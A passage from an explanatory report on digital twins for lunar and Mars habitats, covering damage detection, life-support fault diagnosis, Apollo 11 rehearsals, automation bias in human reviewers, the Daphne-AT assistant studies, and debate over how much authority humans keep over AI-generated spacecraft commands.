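The first estimate of the time to critical was too short, and its 95% range did not include the true value, but the next two ranges did. An estimate that is too short is usually safer than one that is too long, although it could push a crew into a rushed repair. Manikkan and colleagues do not report the average temperature error in degrees, which an operator would need to set a safety margin.

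Each update took two to seven minutes on a laptop, much less time than a message to Mars and back can take. In the simulated tests, the twin identified the damage 11 to 25 minutes after the strike, depending on batch size. That is soon enough to respond to slow cooling, but far too late for a fire like the one in HabSim.

The result is good evidence that the method can find damage from noisy readings on real equipment. It is weaker evidence about a real strike, for three reasons:

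- The twin and the testbed's software both represent the damage as a thinner layer with otherwise unchanged properties. If a real impact also compacted or cracked the regolith, the test would not reveal the error.
- The team chose three of the model's constants by trial and error, and the values they settled on give temperature drops like those in real testbed experiments. A crew whose habitat has never been hit would have no such experiments to use.
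- The twin assumes that the heating is off. In an occupied habitat, the heaters would work harder and hide some of the cooling, so the twin would also have to track their power use.

### Life-support twins at HOME and RETHi

HARSH belongs to the Resilient ExtraTerrestrial Habitats Institute (RETHi), one of two habitat research institutes that NASA funds. RETHi connects the HabSim simulation to the physical components in HARSH, so researchers can replace part of the simulation with equipment. In this report's terms, HabSim is a simulator because no real habitat supplies it with data. According to Purdue University's *HabSim*, researchers use it to compare ways of restoring a damaged habitat, particularly one that has been empty and is about to receive a crew.

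The other institute, HOME (Habitats Optimized for Missions of Exploration), a group of seven universities, has concentrated more on life support. Its researchers Gratius, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed a framework in *Digital Twin Technologies for Autonomous Environmental Control and Life Support Systems*. According to Manikkan and colleagues, the framework combines models of different subsystems and represents the subsystems' condition as probabilities, so the twin can diagnose a fault and predict its effects. The paper also identifies a gap in existing twins, which need an expert to choose the right model for each situation.

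The framework relies on transition probabilities, such as the chance that a healthy fan fails in the next hour. Engineers can estimate these if they have enough failure records. The thermal twin avoids transition probabilities by deriving each panel's condition from physical limits on the model's values, but it still needs a starting assumption about how likely damage is. Serious faults are rare, which remains a problem for both methods.

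George tried a simpler twin on real equipment, a bed of zeolite at the University of Colorado Boulder. Zeolite is a mineral that captures carbon dioxide from air passing through it. The bed has few sensors, so the twin uses a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining a model with measurements, to estimate the concentration at points along its length. George calls these points virtual sensors. The team could check the estimate against measurements at the bed's outlet, but estimates for the middle depend on the model being right.

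HOME's researchers also showed NASA how twins could help diagnose and respond to faulty life-support equipment. A leader of that work described the project as research at a low technology readiness level (Carnegie Mellon University, 2023), which on NASA's scale means the technology is still far from use on a mission.

### A leak or a faulty sensor

Suppose a gauge in the 100-cubic-metre habitat drops from 100 to 99 kilopascals. About 1.2 kilograms of air may have escaped. The air may instead have cooled by about 3°C, which would lower its pressure, or the gauge may be wrong.

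A twin can help distinguish whether a low pressure reading comes from a leak, cooling or a faulty gauge by predicting what else each would change. A leak lowers the reading on every gauge in the connected space, and the habitat has to add air to hold the pressure steady. Cooling also lowers the temperature readings. A faulty gauge changes no other reading directly, but if it controls the air supply, the system will add air the habitat does not need, and the readings on the other gauges will rise.

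Checking one pressure gauge against another works only if they fail independently. Two gauges that share a faulty power supply may drift together, which looks like a leak. Wrongly dismissing a real leak is usually the worse mistake, so it is safer for a crew to treat a pressure drop as real until they have checked. Closing the door between two compartments is a good test because it hardly depends on a model. If there is a leak, the pressure keeps falling only on the leaking side.

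Researchers have studied leaks and sensor faults separately. Manikkan and colleagues cite one method that uses a Kalman filter to track the pressure after an impact and calculates how long the crew have before the pressure becomes critical.

### Trying a repair in the model

George lists "what-if" questions about safety among the main uses of a habitat twin. HabSim already has some of the features needed to answer them, because its users can choose the type of repair, its speed and when a person or robot is available to do it. With a twin connected to a real habitat, the check would work much like the one before an uplink, but it would start from the habitat's damaged state and compare several repairs proposed by the crew or an AI system. The twin would simulate how each repair affects air, heat and power, and the crew would compare the repair time with the time left before conditions become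 dangerous.

Suppose the surface behind a damaged panel is at 10°C and cools by 0.1°C a minute. It will reach the −1°C limit in 110 minutes, and patching the outside takes 150. A 500-watt heater would slow the cooling to 0.06°C a minute, but the battery can spare only one kilowatt-hour, enough to run it for two hours. In the twin, the surface is at 2.8°C when the heater stops and −0.2°C when the patch is finished, so the repair passes.

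If the surface cools by 0.11°C a minute without the heater, it will be at −1.7°C by the end, and the repair will fail. An error of 10% in one rate changes the predicted outcome, so the crew should simulate the repair over the twin's whole range of plausible values and look for ways to save power elsewhere.

Vaccino and colleagues used HabSim to examine how quickly a crew would have to detect a fire. They combined ten rates of spread with ten detection times, making 100 runs, and report that the habitat starts to fail when detection takes more than 470 seconds and the fire spreads at 1.04 millimetres a second. They measure success with a "response margin":

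M = 1 − (time to control the fire / time until permanent damage)

If the crew put out the fire in 400 seconds and permanent damage would have begun at 500, M is 0.2 and they succeed. By this formula, the crew fail only when M is below zero, but Vaccino and colleagues count any value below 1 as a failure. The runs show how a simulator can turn a vague aim such as "early detection" into a number, but a designer should recalculate the 470-second limit before using it.

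### How repairs make the twin outdated

A successful repair can leave the twin inaccurate. For example, the crew of a habitat with two cooling loops might bypass a failed pump by sending all the coolant through the other loop. If nobody updates the twin, it will still include two working loops. A month later, a plan to shut down the remaining loop for maintenance would pass when tested on the twin, even though the habitat now has no other cooling. Telemetry might reveal the change, but only if the right pipe has a flow sensor.

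Smaller changes can also make the twin inaccurate. Crews stack bags in front of vents, move equipment that gives off heat and make spare parts that differ slightly from the originals. George includes keeping a map of the habitat and tracking supplies among the twin's tasks, which would help if the records stayed complete. Recording every change takes time, which a crew is least likely to have during an emergency.

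The thermal twin's settings allow the intact insulation's thickness to vary by only 0.1%. If the crew restored the layer to three-quarters of its original thickness, the twin would have to treat the missing quarter as another strike or ignore it. In the simulated tests, the estimates also became unreliable about an hour after the strike, once the latest twelve readings no longer included enough data from before it. Manikkan and colleagues say the twin should be reset after a repair, but their study doesn't cover how to do that or how to keep the twin accurate as the habitat ages.

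A twin can also become inaccurate during long periods without a crew. George gives the example of a system that restarts after a shutdown and no longer matches the twin's old estimate. Recalibrating the twin removes the difference. But if a sensor has drifted in the meantime, recalibration fits the twin to faulty readings, so the crew should check important sensors against a separate instrument before recalibrating.

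### Continuous data and rare faults

NASA promotes digital twins as a way to monitor equipment in real time, predict maintenance needs and adapt decisions in deep space. The case for them is strong for gradual wear, because a habitat's equipment runs every day and gives the twin a steady supply of data. A bed that captures carbon dioxide, for example, repeats the same cycle many times, so a slow decline shows up as a growing difference between the twin's predictions and the measurements. A habitat's crew can also open a panel or take an extra reading, which nobody can do for a rover on Mars.

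Sceptics have a better case on emergencies, because years of data from healthy equipment are little help in predicting how it behaves in a fire. Mario Bergés, a HOME researcher quoted in Carnegie Mellon University's *The Rise of Digital Twins* (2022), points out that a robot with a list of faults and solutions works only as long as its designers' assumptions about them hold. Ground tests help, but HARSH is a quarter-scale model. If the scale applies to every dimension, it has four times as much wall for each cubic metre of air as a full-size habitat, so its air would cool faster through the same insulation. The Moon's weaker gravity also changes how warm air and flames rise.

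None of the habitat twins described here has flown. HabSim and the model by Li and colleagues are simulations, the zeolite twin used one piece of laboratory equipment, and the thermal twin used a partly physical testbed. *Combining Life Support Systems with Digital Twins* (University of Stuttgart, 2026) reports that digital twins have not yet been adopted for life support. The space station instead uses onboard alarms and experts on the ground.

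The station is also the closest thing to a spare habitat. A life-support twin could run there in shadow mode while engineers compare its diagnoses with the specialists'. Routine wear would provide plenty of comparisons within a year. But the hardest cases, incidents that are both urgent and unexplained, occur only 1.7 times a year, so collecting 30 of them would take almost 18 years.

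## Whether human reviewers catch what the twin misses

Mission teams can rehearse invented emergencies instead of waiting 18 years to meet 30 real ones. A rehearsal tests people and procedures as well as equipment. Testing people matters because a human reviewer is often the last check on a plan that has already passed in the digital twin.

### The Apollo 11 rehearsal

Gene Kranz, the flight director for the first Moon landing, described the flight controllers' training in a 1999 interview. A simulation supervisor, Richard Koos, invented faults for them to handle. He sat in on their planning meetings, noted the disagreements they had left unresolved and the rules he doubted, and built exercises around them. For a couple of weeks the controllers kept failing, either reacting too late and crashing or aborting landings they could have completed.

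Smithsonian Magazine's *Troubleshooting 101 (1201 actually, and 1202 too)* dates the best-known exercise to 5 July 1969, 11 days before launch. During a simulated descent, Koos's team triggered a "program alarm", a numbered code the lander's computer used to report an internal problem. Steve Bales, the guidance officer, did not know what the code meant and called for an abort.

The controllers went into the debriefing believing they had done everything right. Koos told them they should have checked whether guidance and navigation still worked and the jets were still firing, and considered an abort only if something else was wrong. Kranz disagreed but ordered Bales to study every program alarm. Bales phoned Kranz late that night to say Koos was right, and the team spent four hours the next day practising alarms.

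Jack Garman, an engineer who supported Bales from a back room, listed the results in pencil. In *Computer Overload and The Apollo 11 Lunar Landing*, Garman recalls that the list lay under the Plexiglas on his console during the real landing. Apollo teams already had flight mission rules, which NASA defines as agreements on what to do in off-nominal situations, and the list served the same purpose for computer alarms.

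On 20 July the lander was about 10 kilometres above the Moon when Neil Armstrong reported a 1202 alarm. According to NASA's *Apollo 11 Lunar Surface Journal*, a radar switch setting was flooding the computer with useless signals. The computer ignored them when it had more important calculations to do, so it could still guide the landing. In the transcript, Houston took 27 seconds to tell the crew they could continue. When a 1201 alarm followed at about 900 metres, Houston began answering after six seconds. These times are approximate, but the second answer was clearly quicker.

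Koos had not predicted the radar problem, but his exercise showed that the controllers had no rule for program alarms. The rule they wrote afterwards depended on what still worked, whatever had caused the alarm. Similarly, an earlier exercise led a supervisor to ask why the controllers had left the lunar module fully powered during an emergency, and they began writing the power-down checklists that Kranz calls their first line of defence on Apollo 13.

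The Apollo 11 rehearsal had gaps too. Buzz Aldrin, who was reading the computer's display during the landing, says nobody had told him about the alarms, so the lesson Houston had learned wasn't passed on to the lander's crew. He also couldn't recall practising with an intermittent radio link. In the simulator, equipment normally either worked or failed.

It is uncertain whether the list saved the landing. NASA credits Garman's preparation with preventing an abort. Kranz told HuffPost he doubts they would have aborted even without it, because people are more conservative in training than when a whole programme depends on the result. Armstrong said the crew were primed to abort in simulations and to land in the real flight. A rehearsal can therefore misrepresent how much risk people will accept, even if every instrument behaves correctly. The list did give the team a sound reason to continue,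 when they might otherwise have continued simply because they wanted to land.

### When two checks amount to one

Suppose the twin misses 10% of bad plans and human reviewers also miss 10%. It is tempting to multiply the two figures and conclude that only 1% get through. The full formula is:

P(both miss) = P(twin misses) × P(reviewers miss, given that the twin missed)

The second factor is 10% only if the twin's pass has no effect on the reviewers and the plans that fool the twin are no harder for people than other bad plans. If reviewers accept every pass without looking further, the second factor is 100%:

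| What reviewers do after a pass | Bad plans that get through both checks |
|---|---|
| Inspect every plan as if the twin did not exist | 1% |
| Inspect half of the plans and accept the rest | 5.5% |
| Accept every plan | 10% |

In the last row, the mission pays for a second check that does nothing.

Reviewers can miss the same hazards as the twin even if they work hard and never see its result. For example, if one bad plan in ten contains a hazard visible only from the ground, and the twin and the reviewers both rely on images from orbit, both will miss that plan. Even if each catches all the other bad plans, together they still miss 10%, the same as either alone. A second reviewer with the same images would not help. The drivers who changed Perseverance's route near the sand ripples improved it because they had ground-level images that the AI planner had not seen.

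A good twin also makes the reviewers' job harder because it leaves them so few dangerous plans to find. In the earlier example of 1,000 plans, the twin cut the number of dangerous ones from 20 to two. Someone who reviews one plan a day would then see a dangerous one about every 16 months instead of every seven weeks. Reviewers would probably search less carefully in the 15th month than in the first.

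People may overlook a fault because the software raised no warning, or follow a recommendation that other evidence contradicts. Human-factors researchers call both errors automation bias. A twin that passes a dangerous plan makes the first error more likely.

A long safe record can have the same effect without any software. In January 1967 a fire in a cabin filled with pure oxygen killed three Apollo astronauts during a ground test. Kranz says the controllers knew pure oxygen was dangerous but took it for granted because the Mercury and Gemini programmes had flown with it. He also says that any of them could have stopped the troubled test, but none did. His account is one manager's judgement in hindsight.

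Mission teams could measure how often bad plans get past reviewers by testing reviewers as Koos tested controllers. In rehearsals, they could mix known bad plans with ordinary ones, mark every plan as passed by the twin, and count how many of the bad ones the reviewers reject. If reviewers rejected all of 30 bad plans, the rule of three would put their miss rate below about 10%, at 95% confidence. The bad plans should include errors the twin has actually made, since obvious errors would make the reviewers look better than they are. The test would also give reviewers practice at finding errors.

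### The Daphne-AT experiments

Researchers at Texas A&M University have tested how people work with AI advice during spacecraft faults. Their assistant, Daphne-AT, receives readings from a habitat's life-support system, such as oxygen and carbon dioxide levels. When a value leaves its normal range, the assistant alerts the crew, suggests possible causes and provides a procedure for dealing with the fault.

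The Daphne-AT experiments are relevant because users have to decide whether to act on a computer's account of a system they cannot fully inspect. However, Daphne-AT is not a digital twin, and its users diagnose faults instead of reviewing plans.

*Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions* (Selva, 2021) describes an early pilot study in which five participants each received two hours of training, then treated four faults with the assistant and four without it. In the main laboratory study (Josan, Dutta and Abbott, 2024), 12 graduate students each treated five faults with the assistant and five without it. They worked in a virtual model of HERA, a mock habitat at NASA's Johnson Space Center, and followed the procedures that real HERA crews use.

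With Daphne-AT, participants resolved more faults in less time and reported a lower mental workload. Their overall situational awareness did not change significantly, but their scores improved for two parts of it, the demands on their attention and their understanding of the situation. The result is encouraging for people with limited training. But participants rated their own awareness in a questionnaire after the session, and someone who confidently followed a wrong diagnosis may also feel that they understood the situation.

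The team then tested Daphne-AT in HERA itself. Eight crews of four, who included engineers and pilots, each spent 45 days in the habitat. This time the assistant did not significantly change how quickly participants resolved faults, according to Texas A&M Engineering. Daniel Selva, who leads the project, thinks the difference between the two experiments came partly from training and experience, because the HERA crews had more time with the assistant and more chances to resolve faults.

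For a flight crew, the HERA result deserves more weight, since its participants were closer to astronauts in background and lived with the system for weeks. It doesn't prove that the assistant is useless to experts, because the study may have missed a modest benefit, and crews need advice least on faults they have practised. An assistant might help more with a fault that nobody on board has seen before, but such faults are rare in flight and hard to supply in an experiment.

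The researchers also measured trust. *Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne-AT* (Josan, 2022) lists a standard questionnaire for it, along with ones for workload and awareness, but Texas A&M Engineering gives no trust results for either experiment. Even a high score would be hard to interpret, because trust is useful when the assistant is right and dangerous when it is wrong.

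Measuring over-reliance would require a different experiment. The assistant would give a plausible but wrong diagnosis for some faults, and the researchers would compare participants who had the assistant with participants who did not. If the assisted participants did better on ordinary faults but worse on the misdiagnosed ones, the researchers would learn how much the assistant's errors hurt performance, which they cannot learn from average speed and workload.

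In *Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions*, Selva (2022) planned to study what happens when the assistant explains its answers, which could affect how well people check them. An explanation gives the user something to check, but it may also make a wrong answer more convincing.

The other feature is more promising as protection against shared errors. *Virtual Assistants for Anomaly Treatment* (Dutta, 2022) describes a version that combines crew reports with sensor data and updates its diagnosis. A crew member may hear a fan rattling or see frost on a pipe, information that no analysis of the existing telemetry can replace.

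### A simulated rescue on the Moon

The *Mission Operations Digital Twin* is meant to help mission control choose between plans in an emergency. Sein, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Space Teams*, demonstrated it with an invented accident. Two astronauts are looking for ice in a permanently shadowed crater when a wheel on their vehicle fails. They are too far from the habitat to walk back. Their robotic sampling rover will survive no more than two days in the shadow.

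Mission control sends a remotely driven spare vehicle with a new wheel. The astronauts can get home in either vehicle, so the question is how much equipment they can save on the way. The team simulated five options:

1. Repair the vehicle, give the sampling rover a fresh battery, leave it in a safe state and drive home.
2. Abandon the broken vehicle and save the sampling rover.
3. Repair the vehicle and abandon the rover.
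4. Repair the vehicle while driving the rover remotely towards the crew, then try to save both.
5. Drive the rover towards the habitat during the repair, and run the simulation hundreds of times with different amounts of oxygen and power left.

The first option would have left the astronauts with less oxygen and power than the flight rules allow. The fifth produced a deadline for repairing the wheel: once their oxygen fell to 23%, the astronauts should give up and leave in the spare vehicle. The simulations also indicated that the place where the rover stopped hardly affected the astronauts' reserves, because the crewed vehicle was fast enough to make a detour. Flight controllers could use both the deadline and this last result, which is not obvious without a calculation.

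A single percentage makes the deadline look more certain than it is. To save computing time, Sein and colleagues left out realistic vehicle dynamics and moved the vehicles in straight lines over the terrain. Suppose a straight drive home uses 15 percentage points of oxygen, but the real route around craters takes a fifth longer. The drive would then use 18 points, and the astronauts would have to leave at 26%. The team also varied oxygen and power independently to allow for small differences in consumption. Because a long repair uses up both, many of the simulated combinations are less likely than others.

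Speed was another problem. Sein and colleagues predict that controllers would have a better understanding "within minutes", but according to a footnote, the simulations took several hours, with each run taking about ten minutes. At that rate, 200 runs would take 33 hours one after another, or ten minutes if there were enough computers to run them all at once. They expect better parallel processing to help, but had not yet demonstrated it.

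The demonstration showed that one program can build an emergency, simulate several responses and plot the results. It did not measure whether people choose better with the twin's help, because the astronauts were software agents that followed programmed behaviour and flight controllers' decisions were not compared with and without the twin. Researchers could test this by giving two groups of controllers the same accident and only one group the twin. Some trials should include an error in the twin, such as a blocked route shown as open, to measure how often controllers notice.

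### Modelling the team

Simulated astronauts follow the plan, whereas real crews misunderstand instructions, get tired and defer to one another. The "interaction twin" proposed in 2026 would therefore model the team as well as its equipment.

The Apollo 11 alarm illustrates what such a model would have to represent. The lander's computer and the rules in Houston were both adequate, but Aldrin did not know the rules. A model that tracked who knew what could have flagged that gap before launch. For plan reviews, it might estimate how long a reviewer needs, how often they accept the twin's pass without further checks, and whether two reviewers depend on the same data. A team could then give a difficult plan to a fresh reviewer or have someone inspect it without seeing the twin's verdict.

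An interaction twin is harder to validate than a twin of a machine because reviewers, unlike batteries, may change their behaviour when they are being measured. Daily work would supply plenty of data about routine approvals but very little about how the same people act in an emergency, when Kranz and Armstrong both thought the real flight changed their judgement. If mission control relaxed its checks because the interaction twin predicted that reviewers would be attentive, an error in that prediction would add to the errors of the vehicle's twin. The case for using an interaction twin to design rehearsals is therefore stronger than the case for using it to skip them.

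### Who approves commands

Engineers disagree about how much authority humans should keep once AI systems can write and carry out commands. The strictest position is that a person should approve each command before a spacecraft acts on it. Anderson and Simske (2025), in *Robust Testing and Simulation Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence Systems in Spacecraft Operations*, take the slightly milder position that a human override should always be possible and have the "final say". They propose that a new AI system first run in shadow mode, then handle low-risk work such as scheduling, and take part in decisions only after astronauts trust it.

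The gradual introduction is sensible. Making trust the condition for more authority is riskier, because people can trust a system that has not been shown to be reliable. A measured record of the system's performance, including cases in which it was wrong and people had to notice, would be a better condition.

On the other side, Halliwell (2026), in *AI is ready to run spacecraft*, warns that satellite constellations are becoming too large for human operators to manage and asks whether the industry will let AI help. Simple arithmetic supports the concern. If each of 10,000 satellites needs one decision a day and a careful review takes five minutes, the reviews take 833 hours a day, which would occupy 104 people working eight-hour shifts. Seven people could review every decision if they spent 20 seconds on each, but they would have time to do little more than look at the twin's verdict. They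 would still formally approve each plan, but the share of bad plans that got through would move towards the figure in the bottom row of the earlier table.

Advocates of human approval can reply that a large fleet is also a reason for caution. If 10,000 satellites run the same software, a wrong threshold can cause the same mistake in all of them on the same day. A person who has to approve the first few manoeuvres may stop the rest. Advocates of human approval can also propose that software separate routine decisions from unusual ones, so that reviewers spend their five minutes on the unusual ones. Supporters of autonomy can answer that people then no longer approve every command, and that nobody reviews a dangerous manoeuvre if the software labels it routine.

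A team on Earth can review tomorrow's drive before sending it to Mars, but signal delay prevents them from approving a decision that a lander has to make in seconds. Even on missions to the Moon, Kranz's controllers worked with information about three seconds old, and they had to set limits in advance because by the time they saw a problem, it could be too late to escape. Earth doesn't have the final say over an engine burn if its override arrives 20 minutes after the burn has ended. On a crewed mission, the astronauts can have the final say if they have the time and information to use it.

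A workable compromise is for people to approve the limits and let software make the choices within them. Perseverance's onboard planner already works this way. Reviewers can do their check when there is time for it, and they can examine one rule instead of thousands of commands. The rule needs a much more careful review, because an error in it affects every decision that follows.

Rules written in advance can also be too rigid. Before Apollo 11, NASA's managers argued over how much telemetry mission control needed to continue a landing. Many wanted a precise minimum. Kranz and his superior, Chris Kraft, successfully argued for leaving the decision to the flight director. On landing day, the data kept dropping out. Kranz delayed the final decision on starting the descent by about 40 seconds, received a brief burst of data and had his controllers judge the lander's condition from the last valid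 readings. A strict rule might have forced him to abandon the attempt, leaving him only one more. The landing's success does not prove that continuing was safer.

When an uncrewed spacecraft is too far away for timely advice, nobody can make such a judgement, so its designers have to choose in advance what it does when the rules do not fit. The usual choice is to stop and wait for instructions, which fails in a case like the engine burn on arrival at Mars.
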